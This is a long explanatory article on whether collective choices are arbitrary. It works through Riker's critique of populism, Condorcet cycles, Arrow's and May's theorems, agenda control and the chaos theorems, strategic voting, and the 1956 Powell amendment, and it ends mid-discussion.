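# Are collective choices arbitrary? Voting cycles, conflicting voting rules and the replies

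## What does it mean to call a collective choice arbitrary?

A collective choice is a decision, or a ranking of options, that a group reaches from the differing preferences of its members. Social choice theory is the study of procedures for making such choices. It goes back to Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet in late eighteenth-century France, and took its modern form around 1950 in the work of the economists Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow. Many of their findings are discouraging. Majorities can contradict one another, and voting rules that each look fair can elect different winners from the same ballots.

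In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker concluded from these results that the outcomes of voting are arbitrary and that nobody can read a popular will off them. His conclusion spread well beyond political science. Patty and Penn (2015), in *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, mention that the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky made it central to a 1989 foreword in the *Harvard Law Review*. Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, a reply to Riker, recalls an acquaintance from graduate school who believed Arrow and Riker had proved that China needed a paternalistic dictatorship. Riker himself did not conclude this, and Mackie also notes that by no means all social choice theorists accept Riker's reading of the theory.

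### Profiles, majorities and voting rules

The raw material of a vote is a profile: the full list of how each voter ranks the options. The rankings need not be selfish. A voter's preference may be a judgement about what is best for society as a whole, as Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, points out. Mackie gives this profile of 100 voters and three options:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
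|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

A majority prefers one option to another when more voters rank the first above the second than the second above the first. Here 60 voters rank B above A, 65 rank B above C, and 60 rank C above A. B is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner because majority preferences can form a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

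A voting rule is a procedure that turns a profile into a winner or a collective ranking. Four rules come up constantly:

- Plurality elects the option with the most first places. A wins with 40, although the other 60 voters all put A last.
- A two-candidate runoff holds a second vote between the two leaders if nobody has a majority in the first. A and C go through, B's 25 supporters turn to C, and C wins by 60 to 40. Romania elects its president this way, in an example that Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, works through.
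- Instant runoff needs only one round of voting, because voters rank the options. It repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to the next choice on each. B goes out first and C wins again. (With three options and unchanged rankings the two kinds of runoff always agree, ties aside. With four or more they can part.)
- The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot, and elects the highest total. B gets 125 points, C gets 95 and A gets 80, so B wins.

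Plurality and the Borda count are both positional rules, which give fixed points for each place in a voter's ranking. Plurality gives points only for first place.

Each of the three options wins under at least one of the four rules, even though no voter has changed a ranking. This is called rule dependence, which means that different voting rules can select different winners from the same profile. The example also assumes that the rankings are known, which is seldom true in a real election. A plurality ballot records only a first choice, and even a full ranking may differ from what the voter wants. Riker's argument relies heavily on this gap between ballots and preferences.

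### Riker's argument

Riker criticizes the populist view of elections, which holds that what voting decides is the will of the people and should be policy for that reason. "Populist" here does not refer to a style of campaigning; Mackie says that what Riker calls populist democracy is what almost everyone means by democracy. Riker's definition also includes the proposition that people are free when their wishes are law, as the economist Pierre Lemieux notes in a 2021 review for the Cato Institute, *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*. Riker once believed all this and, by Riker's own account, gave it up after some twenty years of thinking about Black and Arrow.

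Laid out in order, the case against populism has five steps.

1. Every voting rule violates some reasonable condition of fairness. With only two options there is little to quarrel about: simple majority voting treats voters alike, treats options alike, and never counts extra support against an option, and no other rule does all of this. With three or more options the trouble starts, and Arrow's theorem of 1951 is its most general statement. Cutting the field down to two beforehand does not help, on Riker's view, since a primary that does the cutting already favours some options over others.

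2. Rules with comparable claims to fairness can produce different outcomes from one profile. Riker imagines an omniscient observer, Zeus, who knows the true tastes of every voter. Zeus still could not predict the group's choice without also knowing the method of counting. Nor can anyone settle the matter by checking which rule gets the correct answer, because, as Dowding puts the difficulty, there is no way to measure the correct answer without using one of the rules.

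3. Suppose the group agrees on a rule anyway. Cycles and manipulation remain possible. In a cycle every option loses to some other, so whatever wins, a majority would have preferred something else. Manipulation can take the form of controlling the agenda (the order in which options are put to pairwise votes) or of strategic voting, where voters misreport their preferences to get a better result. A theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s makes strategic voting hard to design away. If a rule picks a single winner from at least three possible ones, and must work for every profile, then some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting, unless the rule simply hands the decision to one person.

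4. Usually nobody can tell whether any of this has happened. Election results rarely allow an observer to deduce with certainty that a cycle was present, as Kurrild-Klitgaard says, because voters do not normally vote on every pair of options. Strategic voting hides itself too, since an insincere ballot looks exactly like a sincere one.

5. The outcome is therefore partly an artefact of the method, and no one is entitled to read it as the people's will. In Riker's words, it is "as much an artifact of morally imperfect methods" as of what people truly want.

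In the fourth step, Riker accepts that some outcomes may well be accurate summaries of what voters want, but thinks we cannot rely on any of them because we seldom know which ones are accurate. Riker's general conclusion depends on this ignorance, since Riker even allows that cycles arise only occasionally by themselves in fairly homogeneous groups, and expects them mostly where the stakes are high enough for somebody to contrive one. Mackie (2003), in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, a chapter on Riker's closing case, calls this ignorance the obscurity of preferences and complains that most commentators miss how much depends on it.

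Dowding's distinction between strong and weak populism helps explain why Riker needs cycles and manipulation as well as rule dependence. Strong populists believe that there is one correct representation of the voters' preferences and that voting finds it. Riker uses Arrow's theorem and rule dependence against that belief. Weak populists give up that belief and accept that there may be several acceptable rules, but argue that we have adopted one of them and that, by its standard, the result is what the people want. A supporter of the Borda count and a supporter of a Condorcet method could each say this about their own rule. Riker replies to weak populists by pointing to manipulation. Even an agreed rule reflects the voters' preferences only if the ballots do and nobody has rigged the agenda, and we cannot check either condition.

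Another version concerns Rousseau's general will, the objectively correct common interest of the citizens. A vote might be evidence about that interest, as the testimony of several witnesses is evidence about a fact. On Dowding's reading, Riker starts from this idea but quickly sets it mostly aside and treats voting as the expression of preferences. The five steps also concern preferences.

### Voting as a way to remove officials

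Riker still saw a use for elections. Riker argues that populism fails because it is "empty", since a government cannot enact the people's wishes if nobody can find out what they are. Riker also thought populism dangerous, because a ruler who claims to embody the popular will has a ready-made excuse for tyranny. Riker replaces it with what the book calls the liberal interpretation of voting, and traces this view to James Madison. On this view, the only function of voting is to control officials. Citizens can throw out a government they have come to dislike, and knowing this restrains officials.

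This requires much less of an election. We need not suppose that the winner represents a common view, or that the loser deserved to be removed. The Cato Institute review quotes Riker's description of the arrangement as "an intermittent and sometimes random popular veto". Riker thinks voting does its job if it removes some offenders some of the time, and that institutions such as a second legislative chamber and decentralised government can provide much of the remaining restraint on officials.

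Dowding stresses that populism and liberalism in these senses are two interpretations of the same voting methods, so the same election could fail as a statement of the people's will and succeed as a check on those in power. Whether it could do both is disputed, and much of the dispute concerns the word "arbitrary". Mackie reads Riker's liberalism as the random removal of officials, and if removal were random, politicians would have no reason to behave well. Dowding replies that by "arbitrary" Riker means that a result cannot reflect the "true" structure of the preferences behind it, not that the result is random or even unpredictable. Bad officials could therefore still be more likely than good ones to lose.

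### Four senses of "arbitrary"

Dowding's correction removes one misunderstanding, but "cannot reflect the true structure of the preferences" can still express several different complaints. A 1989 passage by the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, quoted by Mackie, shows how easily they are run together. Within three sentences, Mashaw makes three claims that need separate evidence. He predicts that "literally anything can happen when votes are taken", describes the manipulation of majority voting into something like a dictatorship, and suggests that outcomes are probably meaningless because nobody can be certain they are not products of the procedure.

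First, an outcome can be arbitrary because the voters' preferences leave more than one result open and something else, usually the rule, decides among them. Zeus is in this situation, and rule dependence is the result meant to establish this kind of arbitrariness. The preferences can still exclude many outcomes. If all 100 voters in the table had ranked a fourth option D below the other three, D would have lost under each of the four rules, but which of A, B and C won would still have depended on the rule.

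A much stronger complaint is that the outcome is unrelated to voters' preferences, as when a name is drawn from a hat and the chances stay the same whatever people want. It is not obvious that rule dependence supports this complaint, since each rule in the example is a fixed function of the rankings. The support is supposed to come from manipulation and the difficulty of detecting it. In Mackie's summary of the worry, strategic ballots and a contrived agenda mean that an outcome "might tell us nothing" about voters' sincere preferences. Riker's version is that the outcome may be related to what voters want, but we cannot tell when it is.

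People also call a choice arbitrary when whoever sets the procedure can control it, roughly as in the phrase "arbitrary power". Cycles can give a chair this control. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a chair who wants C can put A against B first and then put the winner against C. A beats B, C beats A, and the voters may never notice that B would have beaten C. Results by Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield in the 1970s extend the worry to votes on several issues at once. The chair's power is worth having because the result isn't random, and a chair who knows the rankings can predict it exactly.

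Finally, an outcome can be arbitrary because nobody can justify why this option should have won rather than a rival. The main support for this charge is Arrow's theorem, because if every rule violates some reasonable condition, then anyone defending a rule has to admit a fault in it that another rule may not share. Rule dependence makes this matter in practice, since the choice between faulty rules can decide the winner. Cycles make justification harder still. Patty and Penn observe that in a cycle, whichever option A is chosen, a majority prefers some other option B, so whoever defends the choice has to explain why B did not win as well as give a reason for A.

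One of these complaints can apply to a choice when another does not. A lottery between two people with equal claims to a single place does not depend on what anyone prefers, but it has a good justification, and if it is run honestly nobody controls it. If a constitution fixed the voting rule and the order of votes a century ago, today's chair cannot set the agenda, but the outcome may still depend on which rule the founders happened to choose. Dowding's own wording shifts a little between the senses. When he says that a result cannot reflect the true structure of the preferences, he seems to mean that they have no unique structure to reflect, so they do not fix the outcome. A few pages later he makes the weaker claim that the result does not *necessarily* reflect the voters' sincere preferences, which allows that a particular result may reflect them quite well.

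## How can majorities go round in a circle, and does every rule share the problem?

A cycle can arise even when every voter is perfectly consistent. Suppose 39 people rank three options like this:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | A | B | C |
| 14 | B | C | A |
| 12 | C | A | B |

In an example from the American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections*, 13 voters rank three options ABC, from best to worst, 14 rank them BCA and 12 rank them CAB. The ABC and CAB voters put A above B, so A beats B by 25 to 14. The ABC and BCA voters put B above C, so B beats C by 27 to 12. C nevertheless beats A by 26 to 13, even though A beats B and B beats C. Condorcet published his discovery of such cycles in 1785, and it is still called Condorcet's paradox.

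The result looks less strange once we check who belongs to each majority. Only 13 people, the ABC voters, are in both the group of 25 who prefer A to B and the group of 27 who prefer B to C. To be consistent, those 13 must also prefer A to C. The other 26 people each belong to just one of the two majorities, so they can consistently prefer C to A, and all of them do.

We can also see this by counting agreements. The circle consists of three claims: A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. A consistent voter can accept at most two of them, and each of the 39 voters accepts exactly two. That makes 78 acceptances, or an average of 26 per claim. A majority is only 20, so all three claims can win.

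The American Mathematical Society's column also gives a method for constructing more cycles. It starts with any ranking, moves the bottom option to the top to get a second ranking, and repeats this step until the original ranking returns. The method works for any number of options from three up, provided roughly equal numbers of voters hold each ranking.

### Majority rule with two options

None of this can happen with two options, where majority rule has a claim that no rival can match. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered rules that take each voter's view (for x, for y, or indifferent) and return a win for x, a win for y, or a tie. May proved that only simple majority voting meets four conditions:

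- The rule always returns exactly one of the three results.
- It treats voters alike, so it makes no difference who holds which view.
- It treats the options alike, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- It responds positively to support. If x is winning or tied and one voter moves towards x, then x wins.

Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, lays out the proof in a few lines. Suppose as many voters favour x as favour y, and the rule makes x the winner. If every voter switches sides, y must win, because the rule treats the options alike. But the split is still even, and a rule that treats voters alike can depend only on the number of voters on each side, so x must still win. This is a contradiction, so an even split must be a tie. If one voter then moves towards x, x wins by the last condition, and further support keeps x ahead. The same holds for y, so the rule is majority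 rule.

Hansen also gives rules that fail just one condition each. Counting one person's vote twice treats voters unequally, and requiring a two-thirds majority for x but not for y favours y. A third rule declares a tie unless everybody agrees. Under this rule, extra support never hurts an option, but it usually doesn't help either, so the rule fails May's last condition.

May thought that larger choices reduced to this case, because one could build the group's preferences pair by pair. In the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, which Hansen quotes, Arrow objected that this works only if the group's preferences are transitive, meaning that whenever x beats y and y beats z, x also beats z. The 39 voters show that they need not be. Arrow added that with more than two options, many rules satisfy May's conditions, including plurality and the Borda count, which adds up ranks.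 So May's theorem no longer singles out majority rule when there are enough options for majorities to cycle.

### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps some other rule avoids the trouble. Condorcet, Borda and later writers such as Charles Dodgson and Duncan Black looked for one by studying particular rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow, then still a graduate student, came at the problem from the other end. He wrote down properties that a rule ought to have and asked which rules have them. In their modern form the conditions are:

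- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible profile.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every voter ranks x above y, so does the collective ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single voter whose every preference for one option over another appears in the collective ranking regardless of what the others think.
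- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how voters rank those two.

Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of voters (at least two), no rule meets all five conditions.

Comparing options by majority vote fails only the social ordering condition. The Borda count always yields a ranking, but it fails the independence condition, as the example of the 39 voters shows. B gets 41 points, and A and C get 38 each, so B ranks above A. Now suppose the 14 BCA voters change their ranking to B, A, C. No voter has changed how they rank A against B, but A's total rises to 52 while B's stays at 41, so A now ranks above B. People dispute whether this is a defect of the Borda count or of the independence condition.

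Unrestricted domain is a demanding condition because the rule must work for every possible profile of voters' rankings. If voters may rank options as equal, there are 13 ways to rank three options, so even a committee of three has 2,197 possible profiles. Arrow's reason for the condition was that someone who knows nothing in advance about the voters' tastes needs a rule that works for any profile. He accepted that when we do know something about their tastes, the rule need only handle the preferences that could arise. For example, people dividing a pie who care only about their own slice will never prefer a smaller one.

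The non-dictatorship condition also depends on a wide range of profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a committee of three that decides by majority vote. One member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever is sitting nearest, so he is always on the winning side and counts as a dictator, although he controls nothing. Once every profile is possible, he no longer counts as one, because a dictator must then prevail even when everyone else is opposed. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

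### Why the conditions clash

D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, checks every candidate rule for three voters who never rank two options as equal. With three options, there are 216 profiles and more than 10^168 ways to assign a collective ranking to each of them. Arrow's independence condition requires the rule to settle each pair by looking only at which voters prefer which option. D'Antoni proves that a rule which also meets the Pareto condition and always produces a ranking must settle every pair in the same way. When all three voters agree on a pair, the Pareto condition decides it. Otherwise one voter stands against two, so the rule only has to specify, for each voter, whether that voter wins when alone. These three yes-or-no choices leave eight candidate rules.

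| Who wins when alone against the other two | Number of rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | This is majority rule, which can cycle |
| One particular voter | 3 | That voter is a dictator, and there are no cycles |
| Two particular voters | 3 | The third voter loses every disagreement, and the rule can cycle |
| Any of the three | 1 | The minority always wins, and the rule can cycle |

For each of the non-dictatorial rules, a single profile is enough to produce a cycle. Under one such rule, the first voter loses every disagreement. Suppose the first voter ranks C, B, A, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Only the third voter prefers A to B, but A wins because the first voter disagrees. Similarly, B beats C although only the second voter prefers it. All three voters prefer C to A, so the result is a cycle, even though this rule is nothing like majority voting.

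For larger groups, a standard proof uses the idea of a decisive set of voters. A set is decisive if, whenever all its members rank one option above another, the collective ranking does too, whatever everyone else thinks. By the Pareto condition, the set of all voters is decisive. The proof shows that if a rule meets the other conditions, we can keep shrinking this set so that it remains decisive until only one person is left.

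It starts with a surprising fact about decisiveness, which Endriss (2019), in *Impossibility Theorems*, derives in a few lines. If a group gets its way on one pair against the opposition of everybody else, it is decisive on every pair. Suppose the group can secure x over y in this way, and consider two more options, w and z. Let the members rank the four options w, x, y, z. Let everyone else put w above x, y above z, and y above x, and leave open how they compare w with z. Everybody agrees that w is above x and that y is above z, and the group secures x over y, so the collective ranking must run w, x, y, z. We assumed nothing about what outsiders think of w against z. By independence, then, the group's preference for w over z is enough by itself, in this profile and in every other. (Pairs that overlap need slightly different profiles but no new idea.)

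Now take a decisive group with at least two members and split it in two. Let the first part rank the options x, y, z, let the second part rank them y, z, x, and let everyone outside the group rank them z, x, y. Both parts put y above z, so the collective ranking does too. There are two ways to place x:

- If x is above z, the first part has got its way alone, because the second part and all the outsiders prefer z to x. The first part is therefore decisive.
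- If x is not above z, then y, which is above z, must also be above x. Only the second part prefers y to x, so the second part is decisive.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. We can keep splitting the decisive group until it contains a single voter, who is then a dictator.

This argument uses Condorcet's profile, which the 39 voters fit exactly. Suppose the 27 ABC and BCA voters were decisive, so that B had to rank above C. Any ranking would then have to put either A above C, as 13 voters want and 26 oppose, or B above A, as 14 want and 25 oppose. Majority rule does neither, so it produces a cycle. Arrow's proof shows that every rule meeting the other conditions must likewise either produce a cycle or give a smaller group its way.

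A profile need not be so symmetrical to make a rule fail. D'Antoni gives a procedure for finding such a profile whenever the rule is not dictatorial. For majority rule with seven voters, the procedure produces a profile in which three voters rank the options B, C, A; two rank them A, C, B; one ranks them C, A, B; and one ranks them A, B, C. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 4 to 3.

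### What follows about arbitrariness

Arrow's theorem shows that any voting rule other than a dictatorship must violate at least one of his other conditions for some profile of voters' rankings. One such profile among millions is enough for the theorem to hold, so it does not establish how many there are or how often real voters produce one. In a 2012 interview quoted by the San Diego Free Press (2017), Arrow said "all we're saying is there could be a [violation]". He suggested applying different methods to actual elections to see which of them violates the conditions least.

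Arrow's theorem also doesn't imply that outcomes are unrelated to what voters want. Majority comparison and the Borda count both meet the Pareto condition, which means they never rank an option above another that everybody prefers. The theorem gives more support to the complaint that nobody can fully justify an outcome, but giving up one of its conditions may be reasonable. Arrow described the conditions as value judgements, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most people in the field have moved past the early negative readings of the theorem and now study the trade-offs between its conditions.

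The theorem also covers only rules that work from rankings. Harvey Mudd College's *Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem* uses this to correct the common claim that Arrow proved there are no fair election methods, and lists approval voting and plurality as methods outside the theorem. Approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable, is a good example because a ranking does not show which candidates a voter would mark. But the theorem does apply to plurality if we take each voter's first choice from a ranking, and plurality then breaks independence much as the Borda count does.

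Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, treats Arrow's theorem as a purely formal result about functions that take lists of rankings and return comparisons between options. Such a function could represent a voting rule, or it could represent a definition of the popular will, which specifies what "the people prefer x to y" means given what each person prefers. A condition might be sensible for one and not for the other, so Ingham wants critics and defenders to argue about each use separately. For Riker's case against populism, the definition of the popular will is at least as important as the voting rule. Ingham thinks unrestricted domain is justified for that definition even if cycles never happen, though the argument for this is separate from Arrow's proof.

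### Asking for less than a full ranking

A group may not need a social ordering of its options. Ingham points out that it can make a decision as long as there is one option that no other option beats, and such an option can exist even when the collective preferences do not form a proper ranking. In 1954, James Buchanan complained that Arrow was expecting a group to be rational in the way a person is. Arrow later defended transitivity on the grounds that it keeps the final choice from depending on the path taken to reach it.

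A mild relaxation is to require transitivity only for strict preferences, not for ties, so that x could tie with y, and y with z, while x still ranks above z. Allan Gibbard showed that this gains very little. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, every rule it adds to Arrow's list gives power to a fixed group of "oligarchs". The collective ranking puts x above y when all the oligarchs do, and each of them can veto a preference they oppose. The rule is a dictatorship if there is only one oligarch, and it requires unanimity to rank one option above another if everybody is an oligarch.

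A bolder relaxation gives up transitivity altogether and requires only that there be no cycles. Supermajority rules look promising for this. Suppose that x beats y only if at least q of the n voters prefer x to y, and that the pair is undecided if neither option reaches q. Raising the threshold for the 39 voters from 20 to 26 breaks their cycle, because only 25 voters prefer A to B. B still beats C and C still beats A, but nothing beats B.

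However, if one BCA voter switches to CAB, each ranking has 13 voters and every link in the circle has exactly 26 votes, so the cycle returns, now with two-thirds majorities. A threshold of 27 does prevent cycles among three options. The three links would need 81 votes in total, but a consistent voter can support at most two of them, so 39 voters can supply only 78.

The same calculation works for any number of options. In a circle of k options, a consistent voter can accept at most k − 1 of the k links, since accepting all of them would mean preferring an option to itself. So n voters can give at most n(k − 1) acceptances in total, while a cycle requires q for each link, or kq. A cycle is therefore impossible when k is less than 1/(1 − q/n). When k is at least that large, some profile produces one, a result that Ingham takes from David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks. It holds for every threshold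 short of unanimity.

For a three-quarters rule, the formula gives four as the smallest number of options that can produce a cycle. If 40 voters split evenly among the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, everyone except the ten BCDA voters prefers A to B, which makes 30 out of 40. Likewise, 30 prefer B to C, 30 prefer C to D, and 30 prefer D to A, so every option loses to another by a three-quarters majority. A cycle needs at least ten options under a nine-tenths rule and at least a hundred under a 99 per cent rule.

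Higher thresholds also leave more comparisons undecided. If the 40 voters raise their threshold from 30 to 31, the cycle disappears, but no option beats any other. All four remain eligible, and something other than the rule has to decide between them.

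## Can whoever sets the agenda obtain any result?

For the 39 voters whose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the agenda decides the winner. Suppose a chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third:

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 25 to 14 | C beats A, 26 to 13 | C |
| B beats C, 27 to 12 | A beats B, 25 to 14 | A |
| C beats A, 26 to 13 | B beats C, 27 to 12 | B |

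The option that enters last always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can obtain any of the three results.

The chair can also obtain a result that every voter likes less than another available option. Suppose there is a fourth option, D, which every voter ranks immediately below A. All 39 voters then prefer A to D, but the chair can still make D win. The first vote is A against C, which C wins. The second is C against B, which B wins. The last is B against D, which D wins because the 25 voters who prefer A to B also prefer D to B.

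Richard McKelvey (1976) and Norman Schofield (1978) proved that this kind of thing is possible very generally when voters decide several issues at once.

### Votes on two issues

Political scientists often treat a policy as a point in a space with one dimension for each issue. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is nearer to it. For example, a committee of three might set spending on schools and roads. If we measure both in millions above or below what one member, Ann, wants, her ideal point is (0, 0). Ben wants 10 million more than Ann for schools, so his is (10, 0). Cara wants 10 million more than Ann for roads, so hers is (0, 10). The three ideal points form a triangle.

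In this committee, every policy loses to some other policy. If a policy lies off the line that joins Ben and Cara, moving it straight towards that line brings it nearer to both of them, so they prefer the new policy and outvote Ann. The same is true of the other two pairs. An unbeatable policy would therefore have to lie on all three lines, but the lines form a triangle and have no point in common.

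Charles Plott worked out in 1967 how special the voters' positions must be for a stable policy to exist. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, describe such a policy as a median in all directions, meaning that any line through it has at most half of the voters on either side. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, gives the example of five voters placed like the five dots on a die, where the centre is stable. Any move away from the centre displeases the middle voter and at least one voter from each pair of opposite corners, a majority of three. But if one corner voter shifts even slightly off the diagonal, three voters can agree on some small change, and the centre is no longer stable.

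### From any policy to any other

Without a stable policy, a chair can lead the committee a long way. Suppose it starts at (3, 3), near the middle of the triangle, and the chair makes four proposals in turn:

| Policy (schools, roads) | Distance from Ann | Distance from Ben | Distance from Cara | Who prefers it to the policy above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | |
| (6, 6) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Ben and Cara |
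| (6, −5) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | Ann and Ben |
| (−5, −5) | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | Ann and Cara |
| (14, 14) | 19.8 | 14.6 | 14.6 | Ben and Cara |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, but at the end all three members are much further from what they want than at the start.

The chair finds each proposal by reflecting the current policy in the line that joins two voters. The image is as far from each voter as the current policy is, so a proposal slightly short of the image is nearer to both, and they will vote for it. The image of (3, 3) in the line joining Ben and Cara is (7, 7), so the chair proposes (6, 6). By using the three sides of the triangle in turn, the chair moves the policy outwards. Three more votes take it from (14, 14) to (14, −13), then (−13, −13), then (22, 22), and the chair can repeat this for as long as necessary.

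The chair can use the same method to reach any chosen policy. The chair leads the committee outwards until at least two members are nearer to that policy than to the current one, and then proposes it. For example, all three members prefer (3, 3) to (20, 0), but they also all prefer (20, 0) to (22, 22). The chair can therefore move them from (3, 3) to (20, 0) in eight votes by first leading them to (22, 22).

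McKelvey proved that whenever voters judge policies by distance and no stable policy exists, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. Schofield extended the analysis to smooth preferences that need not depend on distance, and gave conditions under which the chain can be a continuous path. (Jeffrey Banks later found and corrected errors in some of Schofield's proofs.)

These results are often called chaos theorems. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* argues that the theorem shows what an agenda setter could do, and that a setter would want to reach a particular outcome. It therefore rejects the name's suggestion that majority decisions wander at random. In an ordinary legislature, other members can make proposals and amendments too. If Ann could make just one proposal after the committee reached (14, 14), she could propose (3, 3) and win unanimously.

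The chair in the example has unusual powers. The chair knows everyone's ideal point, may propose anything, can hold as many votes as necessary and faces no rival proposals. The members also vote sincerely, choosing the policy nearer their own ideal point in each vote without considering later votes.

### Voters who look ahead

In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock argued that cycles were largely irrelevant to democracy because they would usually stay within a small area of the policy space. According to Law & Liberty, Tullock relied on an illustration, and his article prompted McKelvey to write the 1976 paper, which showed that cycles need not stay within a small area. Tullock may still be right that real votes usually end up within one, particularly if voters can see what outcome the chair is steering towards.

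Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara know all four proposals in advance. In the third vote, Ann slightly prefers (−5, −5) to (6, −5). But she can see that (−5, −5) would lose the last vote to (14, 14), while (6, −5) would win it, so she votes for (6, −5). Cara can reason the same way at the start. She prefers (6, 6) to (3, 3), but (6, 6) would then lose to (6, −5), which is much further from her ideal. She therefore joins Ann in keeping (3, 3), which survives every vote.

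A chair can sometimes control the result even when voters look ahead. If the 39 voters start with A against B, they can foresee that A would lose to C in the second vote, so their first vote is in effect a choice between B and C, and B wins. A chair who expects voters to reason this way can still obtain any of the three results by choosing the order. The option that enters last never wins when voters look ahead, so a chair who wants C starts with B against C and leaves A until the end.

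The political scientist Nicholas Miller introduced the uncovered set in 1980, and it helps explain the difference between these examples. One policy covers another if it beats that policy and everything that policy beats. The uncovered set consists of the policies that no other policy covers. In the committee, (3, 3) covers (14, 14) because everyone prefers it to (14, 14), so any majority that would choose (14, 14) over a third policy would also choose (3, 3) over that policy. In the cycle among A, B and C, no option covers another. A beats B, for instance, but does not cover it, because B beats C and A does not.

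When voters are strategic, majority decisions in many settings stay inside the uncovered set, which is often small. Mackie reports that if voters are more numerous near the middle on each issue, the set shrinks as the number of voters grows beyond about nine. With 435 voters, as in the US House of Representatives, it is practically a single point. In this setting, Tullock's conclusion looks much more plausible than McKelvey's theorem alone would suggest.

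The set can be larger in a polarised legislature, and it is very large when people are dividing money. If three people split 100 dollars by majority vote, any two can vote to take the third person's share. If that share is zero, the third person can offer one of the others a better deal. Almost any division can therefore lose to another. Mackie notes that some legislatures settle such questions by giving everybody something, perhaps because members care about fairness.

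### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Strategic voting can also protect voters from someone who controls which options appear on the ballot. In an example from Dowding, five members of a business school and four teetotal theologians use the Borda count to choose one drink for a reception. With six drinks on the list, coffee beats beer by 40 points to 25. An organiser who wants alcohol adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school ranks all four above coffee, and beer now beats coffee by 61 to 56. If the theologians pretend to like beer least, its total falls to 45 and coffee wins again.

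Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) showed that such opportunities are nearly unavoidable. Unless a rule is a dictatorship or lets only two options win, there is some profile in which a voter gains by submitting a false ranking. Their theorem does not establish how common such profiles are or whether voters would recognise them. Some rules that use chance avoid the problem. Dowding mentions that nobody gains by lying if the group draws one ballot at random and follows it.

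### Rules that produce stability

Legislatures also restrict what members can propose. A typical arrangement gives each committee control over one issue and forbids amendments to its proposals that concern other issues. Kenneth Shepsle, a student of Riker's, argued in 1979 that such restrictions can make a decision stable even when majority preferences alone would not. Shepsle and Barry Weingast developed the idea in 1981 under the name structure-induced equilibrium.

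Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara vote on schools and roads separately. Ann and Cara both want zero extra spending on schools, so they outvote Ben. Ann and Ben both want zero extra spending on roads, so they outvote Cara. The result is (0, 0), and no proposal that changes only one of the two numbers can defeat it.

Ben and Cara would both prefer (3, 3), and the result is stable only because the rules stop them from proposing that change. The result also depends on how the rules divide the issues. Suppose instead that one vote sets total extra spending and another sets the difference between schools and roads. Ben and Cara both want a total of 10. On the difference, Ben wants 10 more for schools, Cara wants 10 more for roads and Ann wants the two to be equal, so Ann's middle position wins. The result is now (5, 5), which is just as stable.

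These rules shift power from the chair to whoever divided the issues. Riker argued in a 1980 article that people choose institutions too, so losers who understand how the rules affect the outcome have a reason to try to change them. That is true, but changing a committee system usually takes much longer than changing the order of votes.

### Laboratory committees

Researchers have tested whether majority voting keeps moving from one policy to another when no policy is stable. In experiments like those Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott reported in 1978, researchers gave each participant an ideal point and paid participants more the closer the group's decision came to it. Fiorina and Plott's committees of five chose a point in a two-dimensional space by majority vote. Members could make proposals, so no single chair controlled the agenda.

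Even without a stable policy, decisions gathered around the centre. Mackie says that no theory of the time consistently accounted for this. In 2006, William Bianco and colleagues calculated uncovered sets for a range of these older experiments and found that 93 per cent of the outcomes fell inside them. This is less impressive for experiments in which researchers had placed the ideal points roughly in a circle, because that makes the uncovered set large and outcomes more likely to fall inside it by chance. But the decisions also tended to fall nearer the middle of the set than its edge, which membership of the set alone does not explain.

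These experiments are good evidence against the idea that majority decisions drift anywhere when all members can make proposals. We learn less from them about what happens when only the chair can make proposals, which is the situation where McKelvey's chain would be most useful.

### The Powell amendment

Riker needed evidence that manipulation happens outside the laboratory, and his leading example became a 1956 bill to provide federal money for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democratic congressman from New York, proposed withholding the money from places that defied the Supreme Court's rulings against segregated schools. He had a practical reason as well as a moral one. *The Powell Amendment*, published in The Harvard Crimson in March 1956, reported his argument that schools built for a segregated system would be in the wrong places once desegregation came.

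On 5 July 1956, the House adopted the amendment by 225 votes to 192, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*. The amended bill then failed. Riker divided the House into three groups, as Academe Blog's *Parsing the Paradoxical Nature of Politics* (2013) recounts. In simplified form, their preferences would produce a cycle like this:

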